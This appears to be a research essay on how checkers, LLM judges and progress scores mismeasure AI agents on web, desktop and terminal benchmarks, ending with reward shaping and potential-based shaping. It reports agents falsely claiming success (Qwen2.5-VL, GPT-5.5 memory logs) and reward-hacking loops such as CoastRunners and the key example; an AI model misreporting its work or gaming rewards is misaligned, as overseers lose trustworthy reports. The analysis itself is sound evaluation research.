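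They found 47 runs in which the agent had met the requirements, or 9 to 14 per setting. These made up 5.45% to 8.49% of all tasks, but 15.5% to 24.6% of the successes, all of which the checker had missed. In some cases the agent gave the right answer in a format that the checker rejected. In others the checker missed a change that the agent had made to the website, or the agent got a valid result and then issued an invalid command to stop.

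The reviewers looked only at runs recorded as failures, so they did not measure false passes, and the true success rates could be lower than the corrected ones. The 47 runs can also mislead anyone validating a progress score, because a score of 1.0 would be correct for each run but would look wrong next to the recorded failure.

*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) compared the verdicts of benchmarks' own rules with expert labels on 1,302 runs by four models across five web benchmarks. When the rules passed a run, the experts agreed 83.8% of the time, but the rules passed only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful. In one task, the agent must find the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The rule accepts only the exact words "Acadia National Park", so it fails an agent that gives the same answer in a full sentence.

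LLM judges tend to err the other way. None of the 12 that Lù and colleagues tested had a precision above 70%, so experts considered at least 30% of the runs that each judge passed to be failures. In one run, an agent asked to buy a box of cereal put it in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it.

Newer judges still make this mistake. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on 1,019 human-labelled runs covering websites, phones and desktop computers. The models accepted failed runs as successes far more often than they rejected successful ones, especially when the agent declared that it had finished. On 284 hard cases, the best judge was right less than 70% of the time and the average judge 52% of the time, which is close to chance. Most of these cases were runs that the human annotators had disagreed on, so the 52% doesn't describe ordinary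 runs.

Expert labels also depend on what counts as success. Rosset and colleagues reviewed 30 runs that the experts in *AgentRewardBench* had labelled successful, and judged 8 to be failures. Under Rosset and colleagues' guidelines, a run usually fails if the agent does something with real consequences that the user didn't ask for, such as buying a warranty along with a product. *AgentRewardBench* asked its experts about side effects in a separate question, which may explain part of the difference.

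### Wrong verdicts on single steps

Model judges are less accurate on steps than on whole runs. In *CUARewardBench* (2025), the Youtu-Agent Team at Tencent collected human labels for 272 desktop runs and 346 steps. The best single judge, GLM-4.5V, judged 80% to 82% of the runs correctly, depending on the prompt, and 67% to 68% of the steps. A judge that approved every step would have been correct about 53% of the time.

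Annotators deliberately chose hard steps, with good actions that weren't obvious and bad actions that looked reasonable, so judges probably do better on ordinary clicks. But a step-by-step score would be most useful on these hard steps, since they have the largest effect on whether the agent succeeds.

The team also analysed 53 wrong verdicts that the judge gave on whole runs. Of these, 36% came from bad reasoning about a correctly read screen, 30% from a misread screenshot, 17% from a misunderstood action and 15% from missing knowledge of the software. In one case of missing knowledge, the user wanted larger text and the agent magnified the entire screen. The judge passed the run, although Ubuntu has separate settings for the two.

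In the remaining case, the agent had compressed an image to under 600 kilobytes, but no screenshot showed the file's size, so no amount of skill at reading the screenshots would have helped. A program with access to the disk could have checked the size at once.

Accuracy can overstate how well a judge labels steps when few steps contain errors. The benchmark in *SeekJudge* (2026) has about 5,000 human step labels, of which only about 500 mark errors. A judge that approved every step would be about 90% accurate without finding a single error. The paper therefore reports F1 for the error steps.

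### How errors shrink the gap between agents

These error rates have a predictable effect on an agent's score. Let $a$ be the false-positive rate, which is the share of failed runs that the checker passes, and $b$ the false-negative rate, which is the share of successful runs that it fails. An agent with a true success rate of $p$ then has an expected observed rate of

$$q=p(1-b)+(1-p)a=a+(1-a-b)\,p.$$

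With $a=0.10$ and $b=0.05$, two agents with true rates of 0.20 and 0.60 appear to have rates of 0.27 and 0.61. The better agent's score hardly changes because its false passes and missed successes nearly cancel out. The weaker agent fails more often, so it has more chances of a false pass, and its score rises by seven points. The gap shrinks from 0.40 to 0.34. In general, the observed gap is the true gap times $1-a-b$, which is 0.85 here. The same formula works for a progress score that averages yes-or-no subgoals, with the true share of subgoals met in place of $p$.

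False passes distort scores most on hard tasks. With the same error rates, agents that complete 1% and 2% of their tasks would appear to complete about 11% and 12%. About nine in ten of the weaker agent's apparent successes would be false. Partial credit has the same problem when agents rarely complete the subgoals.

Rosset and colleagues measured both error rates for several web judges on 140 runs that people had labelled. They tested WebVoyager and WebJudge, which are older judging methods, with the original models and again with GPT-5.2. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

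| Judge | False-positive rate $a$ | False-negative rate $b$ | Gap factor $1-a-b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.67 |

Even under the Universal Verifier, two agents that are really 30 points apart would appear about 20 points apart. That estimate is slightly optimistic, because it comes from the 140 runs that Rosset and colleagues used while developing the verifier. On the 106 separately labelled runs, the verifier's factor was 0.61.

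A newer model doesn't always make a better judge. With GPT-5.2, WebJudge accepted fewer failed runs but rejected so many successful ones that it became worse at telling agents apart. A judge can have a low false-positive rate because it is accurate or because it passes few runs of any kind.

Changing the prompt can have a similar effect. In *CUARewardBench*, one prompt led GLM-4.5V to approve 55.5% of the bad steps and reject 11.0% of the good ones. With a stricter prompt, the rates were 32.3% and 33.9%. The gap factor is about a third in both cases, so the stricter prompt would lower every agent's score without making the differences between agents any clearer.

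### How errors build up over a run

Some scoring rules need only one positive label. In OSWorld-Pro, a subgoal counts as complete if the judge labels any step as completing it. AgentBoard's running maximum is similar, since a false match at one step raises the score for the rest of the run. If an unmet subgoal has a false-positive rate of $a$ at each step and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false completion in $T$ steps is

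$$1-(1-a)^T.$$

If a judge wrongly credits an unmet subgoal at a rate of 0.5% per step, the chance that it does so at least once in 200 steps is $1-0.995^{200}$, or about 63%. A judge could therefore be right on 99.5% of individual steps and still give undeserved credit for most unmet subgoals in a long run. Over 55 steps, the average length of the labelled runs in OSWorld-Pro, the chance is about 24%.

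Both figures assume that the judge's errors at different steps are independent. In practice they are often related. If a misleading file name stays on the screen, the judge may misread it at every step or at none, and then the chance of false credit stays much closer to 0.5%.

OSWorld-Pro also limits how often a subgoal can be falsely credited, because a step can complete only a subgoal that the agent is working on. Subgoals on which agents made progress without finishing took 18.7 steps on average. At a false-credit rate of 0.5% per step, such a subgoal has about a 9% chance of being falsely credited. A judge that tests every subgoal at every step would have many more chances to make this error.

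Rules that require every label to be positive have the opposite weakness, because one false negative is enough to fail a completed task. Suppose a task has ten subgoals and the checker independently misses each completed one 5% of the time. An agent that finishes the task then has a $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, chance of getting ten positive labels. With a plain average of the labels, its expected score would be 0.95. If the subgoals form a chain and one failed label cancels all the later ones, its expected score falls to about 0.76.

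Rosset and colleagues found this problem in their own early lists, where an agent lost points on several later criteria for one mistake near the start of a task. They changed the scoring so that the agent lost points on each criterion only for mistakes specific to that criterion. This makes the score less sensitive to a single bad label, but an agent can also get credit for later steps based on an earlier mistake.

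### Errors that favour one agent

If a checker makes random errors at the same rates for every agent, more runs reduce the scatter, and the better agent eventually scores higher. In the example with true rates of 0.20 and 0.60, an evaluator would need about 1.5 times as many runs as with perfect labels to separate the agents equally clearly. The measured gap would still be smaller than the true gap, but an evaluator who knows the false-positive rate $a$ and the false-negative rate $b$ can recover the true rate $p$ from the measured rate $q$ using $p=(q-a)/(1-a-b)$.

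If the checker treats agents differently, more runs only make the wrong answer more precise. With error rates $a_1,b_1$ for the first agent and $a_2,b_2$ for the second, the observed gap is

$$q_2-q_1=(1-a_1-b_1)(p_2-p_1)+(1-p_2)(a_2-a_1)-p_2(b_2-b_1).$$

The first term is the true gap, reduced in size. The other two are unrelated to which agent is better at the task, and they can be positive or negative.

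Rosset and colleagues used the Universal Verifier to rescore runs by GPT-5 and Fara-7B, a much smaller model, on several web benchmarks. Rescoring widened the gap between the models on one benchmark and narrowed it on another. On WebVoyager, GPT-5's lead grew from 16.0 points with the original checker (90.6% vs. 74.6%) to 33.1 with the Universal Verifier (71.0% vs. 37.9%). On WebTailBench, the gap shrank from 22.9 points to 16.7.

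The formula explains the second result. If the Universal Verifier is right, the WebTailBench checker passed 49% of GPT-5's failed runs but 25% of Fara-7B's. This difference adds about 14 points to GPT-5's lead, more than the shrunken true gap contributes. But Rosset and colleagues tested their verifier on two human-labelled sets, both made up of Fara-7B runs. They didn't measure how often it misjudges GPT-5's runs, so part of the difference could be the verifier's own error.

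Unequal errors can even reverse a ranking. *AgentRewardBench* has success rates for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL on WebArena, the larger benchmark from which WebArena-Lite takes its tasks:

| Who decides | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 42.3% | 33.3% |
| The benchmark's rules | 25.6% | 29.5% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 50.0% | 52.6% |

The experts ranked GPT-4o first by nine points, while both automatic methods ranked it second. The percentages are consistent with 78 tasks per agent, so the experts' gap would be seven tasks and the rule-based method's gap would be three in the other direction. These gaps are too small to be sure which agent is better in general. But all three methods graded the same runs, so luck in the agents' performance can't explain why the methods disagree. Both automatic methods also reverse the order of these two models on a second benchmark, WorkArena++.

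One likely cause is how an agent describes its work. Lù and colleagues found that judges often accept an agent's account even when it is wrong. In one case, the user asked for the item in the second row and second column of a page. Qwen2.5-VL opened the second item in the first row but wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge agreed. Sun and colleagues also found that judges relied more on the agent's narrative than on the screen. An agent that confidently reports success will get more false passes from such a judge than one that admits doubt, even if both fail equally often.

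Of the 102 failed GPT-5.5 runs that the reviewers examined in the best setting of the WebArena-Lite audit, seven had a memory log in which the model recorded the task as 100% complete. The reviewers gave the state of the website priority over the log and never accepted a claim of success without other evidence.

Rules can also favour one way of working. In the same audit, GPT-5.5 with a limit of 15 actions passed 49 tasks both with and without written guidance. After correction, the totals were 61 with guidance and 58 without. Without guidance, raising the limit from 15 to 25 actions seemed to reduce passes from 49 to 43. The corrected totals were 58 and 57, so nearly all of the apparent decline came from the checker. Each setting had only one run per task, so differences of one to three tasks could easily be chance.

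A judge may also favour agents from its own model family. In OSWorld-Pro, GPT-5.6-Sol is both the judge and one of the agents. Wang and colleagues were reassured that it ranked itself below four other models by the share of tasks with every subgoal completed. But by the share of feasible subgoals completed, the three GPT-5.6 models took the top three places, with 92.8% to 93.2%, and the best Claude model had 91.0%. The GPT-5.6 models may really complete more subgoals, but a judge that favours its own family could produce either result, so these rankings don't show whether the judge is biased. A better test would be to compare the judge's labels with human labels separately for each agent.

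Running the same judge several times and taking a vote removes only its random errors. When the Youtu-Agent Team judged each run in *CUARewardBench* twice with GLM-4.5V and counted a pass only if both verdicts agreed, precision rose from 82.9% to just 84.3%. Requiring agreement with a different model raised it to 90.1%, presumably because the two models shared fewer mistakes.

The team's preferred method requires agreement among three verdicts from two models and two prompts. About 90% of its passes and 93% of its failures were correct. But judging by the published rates, it gave no verdict on about a third of the runs. For single steps, a similar combination gave no verdict more than half the time. This may be acceptable for choosing training data, where a team can discard the unclear cases and collect more. In a benchmark, discarding them changes which runs count, and can favour an agent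 whose failures are hard to recognise.

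## Which scoring rules show progress that is not there?

A progress score can mislead even when every label is correct. The formula that turns the labels into a number may give most of its credit for steps that almost any agent completes, keep credit for work the agent has since undone, or rank agents by weights that someone chose for convenience.

### Credit that almost any agent can earn

AgentBoard's shopping environment, WebShop, is a clear example. Ma and colleagues average the product matches on the search, product and order pages, each from 0 to 1:

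$$P=\frac{m_{\text{search}}+m_{\text{product}}+m_{\text{order}}}{3}.$$

In one task, the agent must buy a French vanilla soy wax candle for less than 50 dollars. Suppose it types the request into the search box and a perfect match appears in the results, so $m_{\text{search}}$ is 1.0. The agent then opens a different candle, whose best available version scores 0.8, and orders a version that scores 0.6. It gets a progress score of 0.8 even though it bought the wrong candle.

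The 1.0 for the search page depends largely on the shop's search engine. A simple script could paste the request into the search box and buy the first result without understanding what the user wants. If the results included a perfect match and the first product was a half match, the script would score $(1.0+0.5+0.5)/3$, or 0.67. The score floor is the progress score that an agent gets with no ability to finish the task.

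The 2024 results suggest that WebShop's floor was high. A completed task has a progress score of 1, so the average progress $P$ depends on the success rate $S$ and the average progress $F$ of the failed runs:

$$P=S+(1-S)F,\qquad\text{so}\qquad F=\frac{P-S}{1-S}.$$

The last column of the table uses this formula.

| Model on WebShop | Progress | Success | Progress of failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
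| Vicuna-13b | 73.3% | 21.9% | about 66% |
| GPT-4 | 76.5% | 39.0% | about 61% |

GPT-4 completed nearly twice as many purchases as Vicuna-13b, but it led by only 3.2 points in progress, compared with 17.1 points in success. Its failed runs scored lower than Vicuna-13b's. An evaluator who saw only the progress scores would have concluded that the two models were about equally good at shopping.

Both models could shop to some extent, and some of their failures were probably close to what the user wanted, so the 61% and 66% do not measure the floor itself. Running the paste-and-buy script through the environment would measure it directly.

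High scores for failed runs can also hide an increase in difficulty. From the easy to the hard web tasks in AgentBoard, GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate fell from 25.0% to 14.4%, while its progress rate rose slightly, from 49.7% to 50.4%. By the same formula, the average score of its failed runs rose from about 33% to 42%. One possible reason is that harder tasks have more requirements, so each mistake lowers the score less. An agent that gets one requirement wrong scores 0.50 if there are two and 0.80 if there are five, even though it fails both tasks.

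Scores that compare the current state with the finished one can be above zero before the agent does anything. In one of AgentBoard's spreadsheet tasks, the agent has to fill in a profit column and then sort the table by profit. In the run Ma and colleagues show, the agent's seventh action fills in a single cell and raises the progress rate from 0.47 to 0.49. At about 0.02 per cell, seven such actions would account for roughly 0.14, so most of the 0.47 probably comes from cells that were already correct when the agent opened the sheet.

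A high floor makes capable agents look more alike. If the floor is 0.60 and two agents cover 10% and 30% of the remaining distance to 1, they score 0.64 and 0.72. A high floor can also exaggerate differences between weak agents. In WebShop, an agent that enters only invalid commands scores 0, while one that enters a single valid search can score 0.33. Neither is likely to buy the right product, and the gap mostly measures whether an agent can use the interface.

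### Weights that decide the ranking

ScienceWorld, a simulation of science experiments, awards points for intermediate steps. Ma and colleagues rejected these points because they were sparse and unevenly weighted, and so didn't accurately reflect how well a language model had done. They wrote new lists of subgoals and weighted them equally.

With their new lists, the score changes more often, which helps when most agents fail. But weighting every item equally is also a judgement, because it treats finding the right room as worth as much as carrying out the experiment.

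One ScienceWorld task in AgentBoard is to mix green paint in a jug and then turn it yellow-green. Suppose its subgoals are to enter the art studio, fill the jug, make green and make yellow-green. A second, invented task also has four subgoals that an agent must meet in order. The table compares two made-up agents, first with the subgoals weighted equally and then with weights of 0.05, 0.05, 0.60 and 0.30.

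| Agent | Paint task | Second task | Average, equal weights | Average, unequal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | First two subgoals | First two subgoals | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| B | First three subgoals | None | 0.375 | 0.35 |

Neither agent has finished a task, and every label is correct. Agent A scores higher under equal weights because it started both tasks, while Agent B scores higher under the other weights because it carried out the main chemical step once. Predicting which agent will finish a task first requires knowing how hard each step is and how often agents that complete it go on to finish, and the list of subgoals includes neither.

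Changing the weights can reverse only some comparisons. On the paint task alone, agent B has met every subgoal that agent A has met and one more, so B scores higher under any positive weights. A reversal is possible when each agent has met a subgoal that the other has not, either on different tasks or on different parts of a task with no fixed order. An evaluator can therefore identify comparisons that don't depend on the weights by checking whether one agent has met every subgoal that the other has met, across all tasks.

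Averaging over environments is another form of weighting. Ma and colleagues called the success rates of Llama2-13b and Mistral-7b, 2.1% and 3.9%, similarly negligible. Those rates are averages over AgentBoard's nine environments. In a task-by-task record of their results, where each of 867 tasks counts once, the rates are 1.6% and 6.2%, or about 13 completed tasks against about 50. The record omits some of AgentBoard's 1,013 tasks and about 5% of the individual results, so the two sets of averages aren't fully comparable. Still, a difference of nearly four to one over several hundred tasks is far from negligible. So the success rate may separate these two models, which weakens the best-known argument for the progress rate.

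### Lost work and unlisted routes

AgentBoard's progress rate is a running maximum, so it doesn't fall if the agent later damages its work. In the profit spreadsheet, an agent could fill in every figure correctly and then sort the table in the wrong direction. Most rows would end up in the wrong place and few cells would match the correct sheet, but the progress rate would stay at its earlier peak.

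Keeping the peak score is reasonable for comparing agents' abilities, because an agent that once had a nearly correct sheet has shown that it can do most of the work. But a user who opens the file afterwards cares about its final state, so for that user the peak score overstates what the agent achieved.

A running maximum also rewards an agent for trying many things. Suppose an agent moves blocks at random, and each move has a 5% chance of leaving a required condition true, independently of the other moves. The chance that the condition has held at least once is 40% after 10 moves and 79% after 30. The agent keeps the credit even if its next move breaks the condition. Raising the step limit therefore raises the score an agent can get from random moves, and evaluators can't tell from the progress rate alone whether an agent improved with more time or met more subgoals by chance.

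Checking the final state avoids this problem. In the latest version of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, a program graded the agents' work at intervals. Li and colleagues found 65 runs that ended more than 0.05 below an earlier score, mostly in games and puzzles. A running maximum would have hidden all those losses.

Lists of subgoals can also distort scores by favouring one route. In ScienceWorld's rewritten orange-juice task, an agent that freezes the juice without opening the fridge misses one of the five subgoals, so a plain average gives it 0.80. An agent that opens the fridge but never freezes the juice can also score 0.80.

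A designer can fix the first score by setting it to 1 whenever the task is complete, which matches Ma and colleagues' description of the progress rate. This doesn't correct the scores of failed runs. An agent that takes an unlisted route and fails at the last step may score far below one that takes the listed route and fails at the same point. When most runs fail, such differences can largely determine the average score.

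### How Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench gives credit

Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench avoids several of these problems. The first version, which Li and colleagues published in July 2026, has 46 tasks. Agents have 90 minutes for each and work by typing commands into a computer terminal. They repair faulty programs for analysing climate data or medical scans, reproduce published experiments, play games and answer questions about legal cases.

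A grading program checks the final state of the machine and computes a weighted average of the subtask scores. The weights are equal by default, with extra weight on the final goal where the designers thought it necessary. There are three kinds of subtask:

- **Yes or no:** for example, a service responds or all the unit tests pass.
- **Graded:** for example, the score is 1.0 if a reproduced figure is close enough to the original, and falls steadily to 0 as the error grows.
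- **Repeated:** for example, the score is the share of game levels that the agent completes.

For the repair tasks, Li and colleagues built a complete project, broke it and wrote two sets of checks, one public and one hidden. The public checks cover the command line, file formats and a few simple examples, and they carry little weight. Most of the credit depends on hidden cases with renamed fields, missing values, added noise or rotated images, so an agent that produces a file in the right format but gets the analysis wrong should score low. Li and colleagues required their own solution to score 1.0 on all the hidden cases. They kept 46 of 120 candidate tasks after using repeated runs by DeepSeek-V4-Pro to adjust the difficulty.

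The floor appears to be low on many tasks. Of the 782 runs (17 models on 46 tasks), 241 scored below 0.05. In the second version, no model scored above 0.20 on nine tasks, eight of which involved finding and repairing faults. Agents get little credit on these tasks just for taking part, unlike in WebShop.

Other tasks reward something other than completion. In the chess task, the agent plays a superhuman engine and is scored on how long it survives before checkmate. An agent that lasts 40 moves scores higher than one that lasts 20, though it may be no closer to winning. The score measures survival fairly, but it would be misleading to call it progress towards a goal.

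### Ties and near-misses

Li and colleagues argue that graded scores are needed at this level of difficulty, since the strict success rate can't be used to rank the ten models that completed no task. Even with a pass mark of 0.95, four models tied at one task each. Their average scores ranged from 0.27 for GPT-5.4 to 0.32 for GLM 5.2.

*Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight versions of a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, three times each on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench. Each version's average score varied by at most 0.03 between runs. If larger models are equally consistent, the 0.05 gap between GPT-5.4 and GLM 5.2 probably isn't just luck. But a high floor would also be consistent between runs, so consistency doesn't show that the extra credit brings an agent closer to finishing.

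The ranking by average score also differs from the ranking by tasks passed. Li and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.74 between the two, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The many ties explain little of this difference, because with the published numbers of passes at 0.95, ties alone would lower a perfect correlation only to about 0.98.

Li and colleagues conclude that the two figures measure different things, one full completion and the other sustained partial progress. That could explain the correlation of 0.74, but so could luck, since most models passed between zero and three tasks and one more pass would move a model up several places. Weights and floors could also change how models rank by average score, and a single correlation can't separate these causes.

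Part of the agreement is also automatic, because completed tasks raise both figures. Grok 4.5, the best model in the July results, passed 13 tasks and had an average score of 0.51. Those 13 tasks account for at least 0.27 of that score, and its average on the other 33 is about 0.33. Kimi K2.6 passed nothing and averaged 0.25 over all 46 tasks. The comparison isn't quite fair to Grok 4.5, because its remaining tasks were probably harder than average, but the two models' scores are still much closer on unfinished tasks than overall.

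The argument is strongest for near-misses, which Li and colleagues define as runs that score at least 0.75 but less than 0.95. There were 90 near-misses and 50 passes. They say many of the near-misses failed at the last few steps or checks, and they expect improvement to appear in near-misses before it appears in pass rates. Kimi K2.6 had five near-misses, so it clearly did more than a model that achieves nothing.

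Whether a near-miss is close to completion depends on the task. Kimi K2.6's highest-scoring near-miss, at 0.94, was on a task where agents write test inputs that reach as much of a program's code as possible. Its others included reducing the cost of cloud computing, writing inputs that trigger security flaws, and speeding up a physics simulation, which scored 0.89 or 0.90. On such tasks, the agent may need to improve its solution's performance to gain the last tenth, rather than complete a final step. Getting from 0.90 to 1.00 could take longer than getting from 0 to 0.90.

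All four of these tasks are also among the eight on which models averaged at least 0.50, so a score of 0.90 on them is less remarkable than on a task where most models score close to zero.

Near-misses can also come from a quirk of one task. Li and colleagues found 14 "false finishes", in which an agent stopped early with a score of at least 0.75. They attribute these to poor judgement about when to stop. But seven of the 14 came from seven different models on the same legal task, all scoring between 0.80 and 0.87. The models may share a weakness, or a few questions in that task may be unusually hard or ambiguous. In the second case, more checking by the agent might not have helped.

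### What a pass mark allows

The choice of pass mark changes the results. With a mark of 0.95, Grok 4.5 passed 28.3% of the tasks, but it earned a perfect score on only 19.6%. Across all the models, the pass rate was 6.4% and the perfect-score rate was 3.2%, so about half of the passing runs had lost some credit.

A mark of 0.95 also allows different mistakes on different tasks. Four of the tasks simulate professional work in stages, with exact answers to give along the way. If all stages count equally, an agent can make the following number of errors and still pass:

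| Task | Stages | Errors allowed | Score with one error more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment banking | 19 | 0 | 0.947 |
| Management consulting | 33 | 1 | 0.939 |
| Taking a company private | 38 | 1 | 0.947 |
| Legal matters | 70 | 3 | 0.943 |

An agent that makes one mistake fails the first task and passes the others, even if the mistake is the same each time. A designer who wants to tolerate small errors could instead list the errors that don't matter, which would have the same meaning on every task.

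### The reconstruction tasks

In October 2026, Li and colleagues released a second version with 77 tasks. They fixed faults in the original tasks and the grading system, doubled the time limit to three hours, and tested 15 models. In 30 of the 31 new tasks, the agent must reconstruct a piece of scientific or engineering software.

The designers create such a task by running a working program, such as a simulation of an electrical circuit, with different settings. The agent sees the results for six settings but not the program's code. It must write a program that behaves the same way, and the grader tests it on three settings that the agent hasn't seen. A further check rejects programs that merely reproduce the public examples.

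The average score on these tasks is 0.221 with the yes-or-no check and 0.653 with the benchmark's "ladder", which gives credit for each of six stages. Li and colleagues conclude that yes-or-no scoring discards substantial progress and often labels hours of useful work as total failure.

If every run that passes the yes-or-no check scores 1 on the ladder, the formula from the WebShop example gives the failed runs an average score of about 0.55, which is more than halfway up the ladder. The meaning of this average depends on what the six stages reward, but Li and colleagues don't state what the stages are or how much each is worth.

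Unfinished work is scored differently on the reconstruction tasks than on the other 47, as the table shows for the ladder's two best models. A task counts as solved at a score of 0.95 or higher. The averages for unsolved tasks are approximate and were calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Reconstruction tasks solved | Average score | Average on unsolved | Other tasks solved | Average score | Average on unsolved |
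|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 24 of 30 | 0.93 | 0.6 to 0.9 | 13 of 47 | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18 of 30 | 0.84 | 0.6 to 0.7 | 14 of 47 | 0.57 | 0.40 |

Both models score much higher on unsolved reconstruction tasks than on other unsolved tasks. They may get closer to finishing the reconstruction tasks, or the ladder may give more credit for the same amount of progress. Either way, a score of 0.60 probably means something different in the two halves of the benchmark, and the overall average combines both halves.

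The order of the top two models depends on how many tasks of each kind the benchmark includes. GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-5.6 Sol overall by 0.69 to 0.67, entirely because of the reconstruction tasks, which make up 39% of the benchmark. If they made up less than about a quarter, which would be no less valid a choice, GPT-5.6 Sol would lead.

### Are the first stages of the ladder cheap?

An early stage that rewarded an agent for producing a program that runs, or output in the right format, would be easy to pass and less informative than one that rewarded correct results on new settings. Li, Shi and colleagues built 3,000 reconstruction tasks by a similar method, and their results show how often agents reach each of these points. Their partial score is the share of output values that match, and a program that crashes or produces output in the wrong format gets 0.

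Copying earns substantial partial credit on these tasks. A program that always returns the most common public output matches 34.3% of the hidden values, and one that returns the output for the most similar public setting matches 38.0%. Choosing the best public output with knowledge of the right answers gives 44.3%. None of these methods fully solves a task, because the designers removed every task that copying could solve. The partial credit comes from values that don't depend on the settings. About a third of the output stays the same between any two settings.

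Failed runs by Qwen3.8-Max matched 75.4% of the values on average, compared with 44.3% for the best copying method. This supports the view that failed reconstructions contain real work. However, in the same analysis, 1,591 programs from 2,781 attempts returned identical outputs for different hidden settings. A program that ignores its settings would be unlikely to match three-quarters of the values, so many of these programs may have repeated only some of their outputs, or the 75.4% may cover a different set of runs.

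In a smaller test, Li, Shi and colleagues gave eight models 100 tasks that Qwen3.8-Max had failed three times. Of the 800 attempts, 44 succeeded. In 519 of the 756 failures, the program ran but its main fault was a wrong number, category or shape. A ladder that gave credit for producing a program that runs would therefore give it to about two-thirds of the failed attempts.

One of these tasks is to design a plastic box that snaps shut. The public example is 16 millimetres high and the hidden one is 21. GPT-5.6 Sol's program produced a box of the right height with a lid. The other seven models produced flat plates as thick as the box's walls. All seven plates were valid 3D files, so they would have earned credit at a stage that rewarded valid output.

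Such a stage could also change the ranking. Suppose a scoring rule gave 0.5 for a program that runs and another 0.5 for correct results. Doubao Seed 2.1 solved two of the 100 tasks and produced wrong numbers on 72, so it would score at least 0.38. Grok 4.6 solved four but produced no working program on 62, so it would score at most 0.21. This rule would put Doubao far ahead, although the difference between two and four solved tasks is too small to say which model is better at finishing. Nearly all of Doubao's score would come from programs that gave wrong answers.

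The models in this test faced especially hard tasks, so the proportions may differ in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench. Its designers may also have given the early stages little weight, as they did with the public checks in the first version. The 0.653 average is compatible with both possibilities.

Li, Shi and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on successful reconstruction runs and, separately, on failed ones. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of shorter terminal tasks, the model scored 47.9% with no extra training, 53.6% after training on successes and 46.8% after training on failures. The failed runs were therefore no use as examples to imitate. An agent could still have been close to finishing some of them, since a nearly correct program may need only one more correction.

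Three kinds of data would show how much of the ladder score is progress. The simplest is the list of stages with their weights. The second is the score of a program that can't solve the tasks, such as one that copies the public output for the most similar settings. The closer its score is to 0.55, the average for failed runs, the less of that average would reflect the agents' work. The third is how many failed runs finish when evaluators let them continue from each stage. If runs continued from the fourth stage finish no more often than runs continued from the second, the extra credit doesn't measure how close an agent is to completing the task.

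## When do intermediate rewards change what an agent does?

Training an agent on a progress score favours whatever behaviour earns the most credit, and that behaviour may not include finishing the task.

Suppose an agent has to pick up a key and open a door with it. Opening the door earns 1 and ends the task, and the trainer adds a shaping reward of 0.25 each time the agent picks up the key. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$, here 0.95. An agent that picks up the key on its first step and opens the door on its sixth has a return of $0.25+0.95^5$, or about 1.02. An agent that keeps dropping the key and picking it up again earns 0.25 on every second step, so its return is

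$$0.25\,(1+0.95^2+0.95^4+\dots)=\frac{0.25}{1-0.95^2}\approx 2.56.$$

The best policy, or rule for choosing actions, therefore never opens the door. With a limit of 20 steps, the best policy would repeat the loop until just enough steps remained to open the door. A planning program that compares the total reward of possible action sequences would choose the loop without any training.

### Bicycles and boats

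The best-known early case comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but didn't punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

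Klassen (2016), in lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with a row of four positions and a goal at the end. Each move has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. If the trainer adds 3 for every move toward the goal, a move forward has a reward of 2 and a move back still has a reward of −1. The agent then gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, and without a time limit or discounting, that eventually adds up to more than the reward for reaching the goal.

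In 2016, Clark and Amodei of OpenAI described a similar failure in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, where the boat spins in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites this as a standard example. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe the same risk in robot soccer, where repeated rewards for getting the ball can add up to more than the reward for scoring.

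Rewarding only the first pickup would remove the key loop. AgentBoard's running maximum works this way, since an agent that loses and regains a subgoal gets no extra credit. But then the reward depends on what the agent did earlier, so the state has to include a record of it. The other solution is to penalize the agent for dropping the key.

### Shaping with a potential

Klassen's slides explain a paper of the same name by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), who worked out how large that charge has to be. The trainer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to every state $s$. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives the extra reward

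$$F=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

In the key task, let the potential be 0.25 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise. Picking up the key gives a reward of $0.95\times 0.25 = 0.2375$. Dropping it one step later gives a reward of $-0.25$, which is $-0.2375$ after discounting, so the loop of picking up and dropping the key now earns nothing.

Ng and colleagues proved that a shaping reward of this form leaves the optimal policies unchanged. Any policy that is optimal with the extra reward is optimal without it, and vice versa. One way to see why is to add up the extra rewards over a trajectory $s_0,s_1,\dots,s_T$. For three steps they are

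$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big]+\gamma\big[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big]+\gamma^2\big[\gamma\Phi(s_3)-\Phi(s_2)\big].$$

The terms with $\Phi(s_1)$ and $\Phi(s_2)$ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. For any number of steps $T$, only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

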